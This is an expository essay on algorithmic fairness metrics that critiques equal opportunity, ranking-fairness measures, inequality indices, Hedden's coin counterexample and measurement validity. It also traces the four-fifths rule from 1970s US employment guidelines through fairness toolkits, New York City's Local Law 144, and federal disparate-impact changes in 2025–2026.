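Equal opportunity and predictive parity are more sensitive to class imbalance than accuracy equality. Equal opportunity, for example, compares true positive rates between groups. If each group has only one qualified applicant, each rate is either 0% or 100%, and two of the four possible combinations give a gap of zero, so a perfect score means very little.

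Brzezinski and colleagues found a similar pattern in trained models. They drew samples of 1,100 people from the Adult dataset, varied the share of high earners, and trained six kinds of classifier. Gaps in accuracy and selection rates stayed fairly steady, while gaps in true positive rates became erratic when high earners were rare. They conclude that accuracy equality and statistical parity are the most reliable metrics for imbalanced data.

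"Reliable" here means statistically steady, and a steady metric can miss the harm that matters most. Suppose a hospital screens 1,000 people in each of two groups for a disease that ten people in each group have. The test finds nine of the ten in one group and two of the ten in the other, with 50 false alarms in each. Accuracy is 94.9% and 94.2%, and the test flags 5.9% and 5.2% of people. The gap is 0.7 percentage points on both of the recommended metrics, but 70 points in true positive rates. The recommended metrics' insensitivity to the missed diagnoses is statistically convenient but, in this case, a moral defect. The gap in true positive rates is less stable, because one more detection would change a group's rate by 10 points. This is a good reason to collect more data or report the uncertainty, but it doesn't give people with a rare disease a weaker claim to a diagnosis.

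The method also can't distinguish between metrics with very different commitments. Accuracy equality and statistical parity have identical distributions because exchanging false positives with true negatives turns one into the other. The employer's classifier is equally accurate for both groups but has an 18-point gap in selection rates. With that exchange, it would select 80 people from each group but be right about 56% of group A and 38% of group B. A rejected applicant from group B would care a great deal which version the employer used, but both metrics score the same on all eight properties.

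Treating every confusion matrix as equally likely is also a strong assumption, because it gives a classifier that gets nearly everything wrong the same weight as a good one. Brzezinski and colleagues acknowledge this and defend it as the choice that assumes least. The assumption affects how often a zero gap occurs, but not the arithmetic of small numbers.

Some of the properties have moral content. A metric whose values favour one group before any classifier is examined is poorly suited to comparing groups, so symmetry around zero is worth having. Requiring a metric to behave the same whichever label is rare is more contentious, because it fits the view that mistakes about qualified and unqualified people deserve equal attention, whereas equal opportunity deliberately counts only mistakes about qualified people.

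Metrics for rankings show the same mixture. *Properties of Group Fairness Metrics for Rankings* (Schumacher, Sikdar and colleagues, 2022) proposes thirteen properties for judging fairness metrics for ranked lists, such as search results or shortlists of candidates, where people near the top get most of the attention. For example, a metric should reveal which group is at a disadvantage, and it should improve when a member of the protected group changes places with a higher-ranked but no more relevant person from the other group. It should also react more to changes near the top. Most of the eleven metrics examined had only some of the properties, and several well-established ones met only the requirement that their values stay within fixed limits.

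Schumacher and colleagues' most morally important finding concerns small minorities. One metric, exposure difference, gives the person at rank k an exposure of 1/log₂(k + 1), averages this within each group, and subtracts one average from the other. Zero counts as perfectly fair. Suppose ten equally good candidates include one from a minority. Ranking that person last gives a score of −0.18, and ranking them first gives +0.61. The worst ranking for the minority therefore scores much closer to fair than the best one. They found that most of the metrics behave this way when one group is small, and they urge caution where the minority already faces discrimination.

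An alternative metric, pairwise statistical parity, avoids the problem. It compares every pair of candidates from different groups and counts how often each group ranks higher, so the two extreme rankings score −1 and +1. But it treats a swap at ranks 1 and 2 the same as a swap at ranks 9 and 10. Choosing between the two metrics means deciding whether attention at the top matters more than symmetry between groups, and the list of properties does not settle that.

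Making a metric easy to optimise can also remove information. Software can optimise a fairness metric directly only if its ideal value is its maximum or minimum. But if the ideal is the maximum, the score falls whichever group is disadvantaged, so a low score doesn't show which group the ranking harms. *A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Optimizing a Class of Convex Fairness Measures* (2022) explicitly includes conditions that keep the calculations manageable in its discussion of axioms for fairness measures. Such conditions are sensible for engineering, but a just distribution may not be easy to compute.

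Speicher, Heidari and colleagues (2018), in *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*, took their axioms from economists' measures of income inequality:

- Anonymity: it doesn't matter who gets which benefit.
- Population invariance: copying the whole population leaves the result unchanged.
- Transfer principle: moving some benefit from a better-off person to a worse-off one reduces inequality, provided they do not change places.
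- Zero-normalization: inequality is zero when everyone has the same benefit.
- Subgroup decomposability: total inequality is the sum of a part between groups and a part within them.

A family of indices called generalized entropy satisfies all five. The version they use in their experiments is

I = 1/(2n) × Σ[(bᵢ/μ)² − 1]

where bᵢ is one person's benefit, μ is the average benefit and n is the number of people. The split into two parts is useful, since it let them prove that reducing only the inequality between groups can increase the total.

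The axioms leave open the main question of how to define the benefit. Speicher and colleagues suggest 2 for a false positive, 1 for any correct decision and 0 for a false negative, so that people gain or lose relative to what they deserve. On the hiring figures, the average benefit is then 0.96 in group A and 1.08 in group B, because group B has more undeserved interviews and fewer undeserved rejections. If an interview is instead worth 1 and a rejection 0, the averages are the selection rates, and group A's is higher. Both calculations satisfy every axiom, but group A has grounds for complaint under the first and group B under the second.

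Borrowing an index from the study of income inequality also brings in a view about minorities. Speicher and colleagues compare two classifiers on people who should get a negative label, 70% of them in one group and 30% in the other. When the false positive rate is 80% in the larger group and 60% in the smaller, the between-group part of the index is 0.06. When the rates are swapped, it is 0.04. The gap is 20 points both times, but the index rates it as less unfair when the smaller group bears the heavier burden. They present this sensitivity to group size as an advantage over ordinary metrics. Counting everyone equally is a natural rule for incomes, but here it can hide harm to a small group, as can weighting a meta-metric by group size.

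Statistical behaviour sometimes gives no reason to choose between metrics. *Comparison of Three Models for Determining Test Fairness* (1978), a study by the US Federal Aviation Administration, compared equal opportunity, predictive parity and the constant ratio model for use with the agency's training programme for air traffic controllers. The constant ratio model requires the number of people selected, divided by the number who would succeed, to be the same in each group. The study simulated 100 samples of 1,000 people and randomly assigned 100 people in each sample to a "minority". All three criteria performed about equally well, and the study concluded that the choice must depend on the agency's goals. But both groups came from one population, so the simulation left out the differences in base rates that make the three criteria conflict.

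### Restating a criterion for rejection

Those three criteria came out of an earlier debate about fairness in testing. After the Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination by employers and by institutions with federal funding, American psychologists asked whether entrance and employment tests were fair to black candidates. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces how they arrived at many of today's metrics. Anne Cleary called a test biased if it consistently predicted too high or too low a result for one group, and Robert Thorndike then proposed the constant ratio in 1971. Nancy Cole proposed equal true positive rates in 1973, more than forty years before machine-learning researchers did, and Robert Linn described predictive parity the same year without endorsing it. A report from the testing organisation ACT used the name "equal opportunity model" for a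 rule protecting potentially successful applicants, whatever their group.

In 1971, Richard Darlington showed how much such criteria can differ by restating four of them as limits on the correlation between test scores and group membership. If group membership has a correlation of 0.2 with later success and test scores have a correlation of 0.5 with it, then a fair test's scores should correlate with group membership at 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 or 0, depending on the criterion. If the correlation between test scores and success is only 0.25, the first criterion lets the less predictive test separate the groups more, with a correlation of 0.8, whereas the third lowers the limit to 0.05.

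In *An Evaluation of Some Models for Culture-Fair Selection* (1976), Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick proposed a way to narrow down the possible criteria. They argued that a criterion for selecting successful people should also work as a criterion for rejecting unsuccessful ones. They therefore swapped "selected" with "rejected" and "successful" with "unsuccessful" in each criterion, called the result the converse, and checked whether the two versions always agree.

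| Criterion | For selection | Converse, for rejection | Always agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Same share selected | Same share rejected | Yes |
| Accuracy equality | Same share of correct decisions | Same share of correct decisions | Yes |
| Constant ratio | Same ratio of selected to qualified | Same ratio of rejected to unqualified | No |
| Equal opportunity | Same share of qualified people selected | Same share of unqualified people rejected | No |
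| Predictive parity | Same share of selected people qualified | Same share of rejected people unqualified | No |

Thorndike's constant ratio does worst. The employer interviews 56 people from group A, where 60 applicants are qualified, a ratio of 0.93. To match this ratio in group B, where 30 applicants are qualified, the employer must interview 28. The converse criterion compares the 44 people rejected from group A with the 40 who are unqualified, a ratio of 1.10. To match that ratio in group B, where 70 applicants are unqualified, the employer must reject 77 and interview 23. The same idea of fairness therefore requires both 28 and 23 interviews in group B. The two versions agree only if the groups have equal base rates or if the employer interviews exactly as many people from each group as are qualified.

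The classifier in the hiring example satisfies both equal opportunity and its converse, because it selects 80% of qualified people and rejects 80% of unqualified people in both groups. If it selected 28 unqualified people from group B instead of 14, equal opportunity would still hold, but its converse would not, because the classifier would reject only 60% of that group's unqualified applicants. Equalized odds requires both. Petersen and Novick considered this combination but decided against it, partly because they thought it required equal base rates. Hutchinson and Mitchell point out that it does not, and the employer's classifier is an example, since it satisfies equalized odds with base rates of 60% and 30%.

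Consistency also does not guarantee a good result. Suppose the employer makes predictive parity hold in both directions and leaves its decisions about group A unchanged. In group B, six in seven of those selected and three in eleven of those rejected must then be qualified. With a base rate of 30%, the employer can meet both conditions only by selecting about 4.7% of the group. In a group of 1,500 with the same base rate, it would select 70 people, of whom 60 are qualified, and reject the other 390 qualified applicants. The two-sided criterion passes the test perfectly, but group B fares far worse under it than under the present classifier.

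The test depends on an unstated value judgment that selection and rejection deserve symmetrical treatment. A defender of equal opportunity can reasonably deny this, because even if qualified people have a claim to an interview, unqualified people don't have a matching claim to be turned away. "Qualified people have the same chance of selection" is equivalent to "qualified people have the same chance of rejection". Petersen and Novick's converse concerns unqualified people, so equal opportunity can fail their test without being inconsistent.

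The objection is much stronger against the constant ratio. Its rationale is that each group should receive opportunities in proportion to its successes, and it is hard to explain why groups should not then receive rejections in proportion to their failures. The test is therefore best used to ask a metric's defender whether the reason for the metric also applies to rejection. A defender who can explain why it does not has stated part of the metric's purpose.

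Petersen and Novick abandoned parity and recommended choosing the policy with the highest expected utility, which requires someone to assign a value to each outcome. Linn similarly wrote that year that "values are implicit in the models" and that researchers needed to deal with them explicitly. Hutchinson and Mitchell find that work on mathematical definitions of test fairness then almost stopped. In 2001, Cole concluded that decades of research had produced no analysis that could show unequivocally whether a test was fair.

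### Coins in two rooms

A single convincing counterexample can refute a universal claim, and philosopher Brian Hedden's *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) uses one against nearly all the standard metrics. Each person in two rooms has a coin, and the coins have different biases. Each coin is labelled with its true chance of landing heads. A predictor uses that chance as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above 50%. It ignores which room the person is in, uses all the available information, and applies the same rule to everyone. Hedden considers it perfectly fair.

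Suppose room A has twelve coins with a 75% chance of heads and eight with a 12.5% chance, while room B has ten coins with a 60% chance and ten with a 40% chance. If the coins land heads at exactly these rates, ten people in each room get heads.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Share who get heads (base rate) | 50% | 50% |
| Share predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 90% | 60% |
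| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| Precision | 75% | 60% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 60% |

The predictor violates statistical parity, equal opportunity, equalized odds, predictive parity and accuracy equality. It satisfies only calibration within groups, because 75% of the people with a score of 0.75 do get heads, and likewise for the other scores. The base rates are equal, so the example doesn't depend on the usual impossibility results. The predictor does worse in room B only because the coins there are closer to even. Hedden concludes that none of the violated criteria is necessary for a predictor to be fair. He leaves open whether a fair predictor could still produce injustice through the way people use it.

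*Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance* (Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts, 2008) shows that a test which measures ability in the same way in two groups will generally have different error rates in them if their average abilities differ. Suppose 90% of highly able people and 60% of moderately able people pass a test, whatever their group, and that both kinds are qualified. If group A has 40 highly able and 20 moderately able members, 48 of its 60 qualified members pass, or 80%. If group B has 10 and 20, 21 of its 30 qualified members pass, or 70%. The test violates equal opportunity, even though nobody would have had a better chance of passing as a member of the other group.

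Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues replied to Hedden in *People Are Not Coins* (2022). They point out that a recidivism or credit model judges a person by what happened to similar people in the data, whereas the label on a coin describes that coin alone. They argue that this difference matters morally, so a condition that is unnecessary for fair predictions about coins may still be necessary when people are judged this way.

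This is the strongest reply, because the coin case is unusually simple. Each label gives the person's true chance, so nobody could have made a better prediction. In real systems, the developer chooses which features to collect and whose data to learn from. If the coins in room B seemed close to even only because someone had misread their labels through carelessness, the lower accuracy there would be grounds for a legitimate complaint. In *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, Lazar and Stone make the related argument that a model's poorer performance for systematically disadvantaged groups can be grounds for moral criticism even apart from its later effects.

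The reply shows only that unequal error rates may have an unjust cause when a model relies on group data. An auditor would still have to find out whether they do, so the reply does not restore the metrics as necessary conditions. Borsboom and colleagues' result also applies to people, and to tests that work equally well for everyone.

*Algorithmic Fairness and Base Rate Tracking* (Eva, 2022) proposes a different criterion, that the difference between groups in average score should match the difference in their base rates. The coin predictor passes, since the average score and the base rate are both 50% in each room. But a poor predictor that ignored every label and gave everyone in both rooms a score of 0.5 would also pass.

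Hedden's argument succeeds against anyone who treats a violated metric as proof that a predictor is unfair. It has less force against a metric that expresses a claim about benefits. Suppose people whose coins land heads deserve a prize, and the organisers hand out prizes in advance to everyone predicted to get heads. Then 90% of the deserving people in room A win one, but only 60% in room B. Deserving people in room B can justifiably complain that the organisers relied on predictions when waiting for the coins to land would have been fairer, and so can the one deserving person in room A who missed out. Equal opportunity detects this problem without showing that the predictor caused it. A group metric used this way is evidence that needs an explanation, and the explanation may be innocent.

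### Whether the number measures what its name promises

Social scientists face a similar difficulty when they measure something they cannot observe directly, such as intelligence or poverty. They distinguish the concept, which they call the construct, from the procedure that produces a number for it, and call the procedure valid if the number tracks the construct. Jacobs and Wallach brought this approach to fairness metrics in *Measurement and Fairness* (2021). They argue that many disputes about fairness formulas are really disputes about the construct, that is, about what fairness is.

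Validity has several aspects, and they expose different weaknesses in the employer's claim to offer equal opportunity:

- Content validity: does the measure cover the whole concept? The true positive rate covers who gets an interview, but not how the interviewers treat them or who heard about the job.
- Convergent validity: does it agree with other measures of the same thing? If a second panel of recruiters relabelled the applicants and the 80% rates came apart, the figure would lose much of its authority.
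- Discriminant validity: does it also respond to things outside the concept? Borsboom and colleagues' result suggests that it does, because the rate depends partly on how many qualified applicants are well above the bar.
- Consequential validity: what happens when people act on it? A metric that rewards levelling down does poorly here.

A metric's name can hide such gaps. A reader of the employer's report may well assume that "equal opportunity" means the broader philosophical idea, although the formula begins only with a recorded label.

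Generative models make these problems worse because there is often no list of applicants or clear decision to count. Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement of (Un)fairness for Generative AI*, describe metrics that compare how often a model associates words such as "engineer" with men and women, others that use a second model to compare outputs after someone changes "she" to "he", and others that count words from a list of insults. One review they cite found 15 metrics for generated text alone. They believe designers often go straight from a vague aim, such as avoiding bias, to a formula without saying exactly what unfairness would be in the case at hand.

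For that missing step, they ask designers to specify three things: the harm or benefit, the morally arbitrary factors that should make no difference to it, and the morally decisive factors that may justify a difference. Fairness then requires

F(b | s, d) = F(b | s′, d)

where F is the distribution of the benefit b, s and s′ are two values of the arbitrary factors, and d is the level of the decisive ones. The formula closely resembles the general form that Baumann and colleagues use, with d in place of the claim condition, but it compares whole distributions instead of averages.

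Suppose a model writes job references from a list of a candidate's achievements. The benefit is the strength of the reference, the candidate's sex is arbitrary, and the achievements are decisive. A metric that counts insults would probably be zero for both men and women, even if the model wrote weaker references for women than for men with the same achievements. So even an excellent measure of insults might be almost useless for measuring unfairness in references. Comparing average strength could also mislead. If every man's reference rated 6 out of 10, while half the women's rated 3 and half rated 9, the averages would match, but only women would risk getting a 3.

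Validity is probably the most useful of the four tests because an evaluator cannot apply it without saying what the metric is meant to measure. If a metric has no stated purpose, somebody must supply one first, and whoever does so largely decides the result. Truong and colleagues include subscription status and literacy among their examples of decisive factors. A medical chatbot that gives worse answers to people who write poorly will pass if the evaluator accepts literacy as decisive, and fail on the same data if the evaluator considers it arbitrary.

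Truong and colleagues intend their framework to suit many philosophical views, and it is flexible about benefits and claims. But it requires people with the same claim to have equal prospects. Someone who believes fairness means an adequate minimum for everyone would reject it as a definition, no matter how a designer filled in its three parts.

### Stating the desiderata first

Himmelreich, Hsu and colleagues avoid some of this circularity in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024). They consider intersectional subgroups, which are often so small that an auditor can hardly tell whether a model treats them fairly. They call this a moral as well as a statistical problem. They first develop a list of properties that a solution ought to have, then sketch a method based on hypothesis testing and assess it against that list.

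The result of a fairness audit can depend on which presumption the auditor starts from. Suppose an employer aims to select 80% of qualified applicants in every subgroup, and selects six of the ten qualified applicants in one subgroup. Even if the classifier's true rate for that subgroup is 80%, it will select six or fewer out of ten about 12% of the time, so by the usual 5% convention the auditor has no significant evidence of unfairness. But the auditor could instead presume that the rate is unacceptably low, say below 70%, and look for evidence against that. Selecting six out of ten provides none. The sample therefore doesn't establish whether the classifier is fair or unfair.

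Statistics can't decide which presumption is right. An auditor who mainly wants to avoid accusing an employer because of chance will prefer the ordinary test. One who mainly wants to avoid missing unfairness because a subgroup is small will prefer the reversed test, or will require the employer to collect more data. Once the auditor writes down this priority, they can say which test fails to meet it and why, and the employer can dispute the priority instead of the arithmetic.

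Stating what a metric should do also changes what the other tests can show. In the screening example, the requirement to "reveal when the test misses more sick people in one group" rules out accuracy equality, however steady its values are. If the purpose is to protect qualified applicants, it matters little if the metric disagrees with its converse for rejection. If the purpose is to detect a flawed predictor, Hedden's coins are a serious objection, and the auditor should check how well the model measures individuals before blaming it for unequal error rates.

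In Mendez and Kampik's definitions, a fairness measure applies only to a scenario that already lists the people, the resources and relevant attributes such as need. Suppose six people each need 10, 20 or 30 units of a resource, and each receives 30. The result satisfies equality, because everyone gets the same amount, and equity, because everyone gets at least what they need. It violates strict equity, which requires everyone to get exactly what they need. To judge whether that violation is a fault, we need to know whether the resource is scarce enough for the excess to matter.

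A stated purpose can also be self-serving. An employer that already knows its classifier satisfies equal opportunity (equal true positive rates across groups) can easily write a purpose that only this metric fulfils. A stated purpose is therefore more credible if the employer wrote it before seeing the results and if it could have led to a different metric.

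## The four-fifths rule and the ratio that fairness toolkits made of it

Unlike most fairness metrics, the impact ratio came with a stated purpose. US government agencies adopted it in the 1970s to decide quickly which employers' hiring tests to examine more closely. Developers of fairness software later adopted the ratio and its threshold of 0.8, often naming the ratio after the law itself, and used them to decide whether a model is fair.

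### Griggs and the three steps

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employers from discriminating because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court applied the law to requirements that looked neutral. Duke Power hired only people who had a high school education or passed a general intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to doing the job well, and both kept out black applicants at a higher rate than white applicants. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company because Congress had aimed the law at "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation". Lawyers call this doctrine disparate impact, and Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991.

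*Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) sets out the three steps of a disparate-impact case, then argues that the doctrine needs narrowing. It comes from the Office of Legal Counsel, the part of the Justice Department that advises the government on the law.

1. Disparity. The person complaining must show that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact on a protected group.
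2. Business justification. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. Less discriminatory alternative. If the employer succeeds, the person complaining can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less impact.

Suppose a rejected applicant from group B sues the employer in the hiring example. At the first step, the applicant could cite the selection rates of 56% and 38%. If every applicant had the same chance of selection, a gap of 18 points or more would arise only about 1% of the time, so a court would probably accept it as evidence of a disparity. The impact ratio of 0.68 is relevant only at this step. At the second, the employer could point out that its classifier selects 80% of the qualified applicants in each group, though it would also have to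 defend the label "qualified". At the third, the applicant could look for another classifier that finds as many qualified people with a smaller gap, but Raghavan and Kim note in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* that very few plaintiffs win at this step.

### A rule of thumb for investigators

Papers on machine learning sometimes trace the four-fifths rule to Griggs, but the Court set no ratio. Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, trace the rule to guidelines that California's Fair Employment Practice Commission issued in 1972. They found no official reason for choosing 80%. According to an anecdotal account, the drafters wanted a statistical test but settled for a ratio because they knew that the Commission's staff could not carry out such a test. They chose 80% as a compromise between a camp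 that favoured 70% and one that favoured 90%.

Four federal agencies adopted the rule in their 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. One was the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII. The agencies "generally" regard an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, their term for the disparity in the first step. The EEOC was then handling up to 80,000 investigations a year and had to set priorities. The agencies explained in a 1979 set of questions and answers that the rule was "not intended as a legal definition".

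The Guidelines contain exceptions to the four-fifths rule. A smaller difference in selection rates can count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if few people applied. Investigators should also consider how the employer's conduct affected who applied. A recruitment drive may lower a group's selection rate by bringing in many more applicants from that group, while a history of discrimination may discourage people from applying.

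Courts have generally declined to use the ratio for the first step, preferring tests of statistical significance. Raghavan and Kim conclude that a ratio below four-fifths is neither necessary nor sufficient for a finding of disparate impact. In a 2021 case that Watkins and Chen cite, a federal court ruled that an employer could not defend itself merely by satisfying the four-fifths rule when other tests showed a significant disparity.

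Passing the four-fifths rule spared employers a validation study, which provides evidence that a test measures something the job requires. The agencies asked for one only if the test had an adverse impact. Validation is technical and expensive, so employers had a reason to aim for 0.8 long before anyone put the number into software.

### Ten applicants and ten thousand

The exceptions matter because a ratio contains no information about how many people it describes. Compare two employers:

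| | Small employer | Large employer |
|---|---|---|
| More selected group | 4 of 10 (40%) | 5,000 of 10,000 (50%) |
| Less selected group | 3 of 10 (30%) | 4,100 of 10,000 (41%) |
| Impact ratio | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Four-fifths rule | Fails | Passes |
| Could chance explain the gap? | Easily | Almost certainly not |

The small employer fails, but its ratio would have been 1 if it had selected one more applicant from the second group. Even if all 20 applicants had the same 35% chance of selection, the ratio would fall below 0.8 about seven times in ten. The large employer passes although 900 fewer people from one group get interviews, a gap that chance would practically never produce. An investigator who followed the Guidelines in full could set the first case aside and pursue the second, but software that checks only whether the ratio is below 0.8 wrongly flags the first and misses the second.

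Raghavan and Kim give a similar example of two firms that each hire 30% of men and 20% of women. One firm has 100 applicants of each sex and the other has ten. If the smaller firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, it would have appeared to disadvantage men. They rightly call the disparity at the larger firm "clearly more meaningful", but even there a gap this large would arise by chance about 10% of the time.

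A significance test has the opposite weakness. With 100,000 applicants in each group, selection rates of 50% and 49% differ significantly, though few people would think the difference justifies a lawsuit. Courts therefore consider both the size of a gap and its significance, and don't apply a fixed formula to either.

### How the ratio became "disparate impact"

The version that computer scientists use goes back to a 2015 paper by Feldman and colleagues, *Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact*. They defined a dataset as having disparate impact if

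P(D = 1 | G = minority) / P(D = 1 | G = majority) ≤ 0.8

Watkins and Chen compare this definition with the Guidelines phrase by phrase and find several changes, each of which removes something that mattered.

| In the Guidelines | In the metric | What the change removes |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies will generally regard a low ratio as evidence | A low ratio is the definition | Proof of cause, business justification and alternatives |
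| Employment decisions | Any favourable decision | The setting for which the agencies chose 0.8 |
| Each race, sex or ethnic group | One attribute with two values | Differences among the groups on either side |
| Comparison with the group that has the highest rate | Comparison with the majority | Disparities that disadvantage the majority |

Comparing only two groups can hide a serious disparity. Suppose an employer selects 500 of 1,000 white applicants, 55 of 100 Asian applicants and 15 of 50 black applicants. Combining the last two groups gives a selection rate of 70/150, or 47%, and a ratio of 0.93 to the white applicants' rate of 50%. Under the Guidelines, an investigator would compare the black applicants' rate of 30% with the Asian applicants' 55% and get a ratio of 0.55.

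Using the majority as the benchmark causes a different error. If group B were the majority in the hiring example, the metric would be 56/38, or 1.47, and the classifier would pass, although the ratio under the Guidelines would still be 0.68. Some toolkits avoid this by also flagging ratios above 1.25. Title VII protects members of both majority and minority groups.

Fairness toolkits then spread the ratio. Watkins and Chen examined seven of them in February 2022.

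| Tool | Its name for the ratio | Suggests 80%? | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairlearn | Selection rate ratio | No | 391,898 |
| AI Fairness 360 | Disparate impact ratio | Yes | 178,736 |
| Aequitas | Impact parity | Yes | 83,750 |
| Audit-AI | 4/5 test | Yes | 21,159 |
| Salesforce Einstein | Disparate impact | Yes | Not available |
| Fairplay Mortgage Fairness Monitor | Adverse impact ratio | Yes | Not available |
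| H2O.ai | Adverse impact ratio | Yes | Not available |

Some of these tools applied the threshold outside employment, the setting it was written for. A tutorial for AI Fairness 360 applied it to data on medical spending, and Fairplay's tool applied it to mortgages, although the federal regulations on fair lending do not mention the four-fifths rule. Aequitas extended the threshold to other metrics, including the false positive rate, for which the Guidelines have no such rule. The documentation for Audit-AI incorrectly described 0.80 as "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC".

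Fairlearn's developers left out the legal name and the threshold, and their documentation warns about moving a measure from one setting to another. But Watkins and Chen found a data scientist who looked for a threshold in Fairlearn and, when there was none, took 80% from AI Fairness 360.

The survey shows what the tools suggested, not how often anyone followed the suggestion, and the developers may have changed their documentation since 2022. Watkins and Chen acknowledge that they cannot prove that the 2015 paper caused the spread, and that Feldman and colleagues presented 0.8 as a notational convenience. But the objection to calling a ratio "disparate impact" doesn't depend on how often the tools' advice was followed or on what caused the spread. A developer who reads "disparate impact: none" in a software report has good reason to think that a legal question has been answered, although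 the software has examined only part of the first step of the legal analysis.

The name also suggests the wrong remedy. Several toolkits offer a "disparate impact remover", which alters the data until the ratio is acceptable. In a legal case, the remedy depends on which practice caused the disparity, so somebody has to identify that practice. If group B's applicants score badly because the classifier penalises employment gaps that are irrelevant to the job, the employer should remove the penalty. Adjusting the data to reach 0.8 might leave it in place for everyone else with such gaps.

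### A test of past decisions as a goal for new models

Courts apply the four-fifths ratio to decisions that an employer has already made, but developers often use it as a condition that a model must meet before it makes any decisions. Raghavan and Kim describe this as changing the software's instruction from finding the most accurate model to finding the most accurate model whose selection ratio is at least four-fifths. Developers of hiring tools often do this by hand. They test a model, remove the data that contribute most to the gap in selection rates, rebuild the model and repeat until it passes.

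The ratio leaves out information that developers have and courts usually lack. A court has no outcomes for rejected applicants, so it may have to rely on selection rates. Developers have a dataset of past outcomes, so they can check whether scores are calibrated within groups, or whether predictions are less accurate for one group.

Raghavan and Kim recognise that selection rates are useful because they don't depend on labels, which may be biased. A developer who checks selection rates and also runs a check that uses labels can look for disagreement between the two, but a developer who only has to meet the ratio has no reason to run the second check.

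A developer can also change the ratio without changing the model. The classifier in the hiring example selects 38 of 100 people from group B and fails at 0.68. Suppose the developer adds 20 qualified people from group B to the test data, and the classifier selects 16 of them. Group B's selection rate rises to 54/120, or 45%, and the ratio to just over 0.80. The same classifier now passes, but real applicants from group B are no better off. If the standard is statistical significance instead, a developer can improve the result by testing on fewer people.

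Such choices need not be dishonest. A company that sells one model to many employers has to guess who will apply to each of them, and a model that meets the four-fifths rule with applicants in New York may fail it with applicants in Atlanta. When software searches a website and recommends ten candidates to a recruiter, it isn't clear who counts as an applicant. The denominator of the selection rate could be everyone on the site, everyone in the industry or everyone with the right qualifications, and each choice may give a different ratio.

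Raghavan and Kim point out that industrial psychologists used the four-fifths rule to design tests long before machine learning. The psychologists usually judged the ratio and a test's validity together. But automatic optimisation settles the trade-off in advance, and the developer may never see the other available models.

### New York City's published ratio

New York City made the ratio part of a legal duty in Local Law 144 of 2021, which it began enforcing in July 2023. The law covers automated tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions about hiring and promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results.

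Auditors must calculate the impact ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, using the category with the highest selection rate as the benchmark. This restores the Guidelines' benchmark, which the 2015 definition had replaced with the majority. It also means that a very small category can set the benchmark. If a category has three applicants and the employer selects all three, its rate is 100%, and group A's ratio in the hiring example would drop from 1 to 0.56. Auditors are therefore allowed to leave out categories that make up less than 2% of the data.

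The rules set no minimum ratio. The employer in the hiring example could publish its ratio of 0.68 and keep using the classifier, although ordinary discrimination law would still apply. In the terms used earlier, the city requires a measure without making it a criterion or a constraint. Applicants and researchers get a figure they can question, and employers have less reason to manipulate it than if they had to meet a minimum. But readers may still judge the published ratio against the familiar 0.8 threshold.

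For tools that produce scores, auditors replace the selection rate with the share of a category that scores above the median of the whole sample. The employer may use a very different cutoff. Suppose 50 of 100 people in each group score above the median, so the published ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 16 of them are from group A, the selection rates are 16% and 4%, a ratio of 0.25. The law has adopted the median-based ratio, but the employer in this example didn't use the median to decide whom to interview.

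### Changes to US law in 2025 and 2026

The federal government has turned against disparate impact, the legal doctrine that gave the ratio its name. In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to eliminate disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible", as quoted in the law firm Crowell & Moring's briefing *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). In December 2025, the Justice Department removed the doctrine from its regulations under Title VI, which covers organisations that receive federal money. The EEOC also decided to stop investigations based on disparate impact, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green.

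On 9 June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's interpretation of disparate impact, including the Uniform Guidelines, is unconstitutional. It proposed reading Title VII more narrowly at each of the three steps, but did not declare the statute void or ask Congress to repeal the doctrine.

- The person complaining must show that the employer's particular practice caused the disparity, and that outside factors or other practices did not.
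- The employer need only show that the practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests, background checks and similar requirements count as job-related unless someone shows otherwise.
- The person complaining must prove that an alternative would have less impact and work equally well, including on cost. If that is reasonably debatable, the employer wins.

The Office criticizes the validation requirements and does not discuss the four-fifths ratio. But the Guidelines used the ratio to show when an employer needed to validate a test, so it would serve little purpose there if employers no longer had to validate tests.

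Other agencies followed. The Office of Personnel Management removed references to the Guidelines from the federal hiring rules on 31 July. Federal agencies must still use job-related selection procedures. The law firm NT Lakis expects little practical effect on private employers. The Department of Labor's *Rescission of Executive Order 11246 Implementing Regulations*, in effect since 26 October, withdrew the regulations for federal contractors, including the department's own copy of the Guidelines. HR Daily Advisor reported that this also ended contractors' duty to prepare affirmative action plans based on race and sex.

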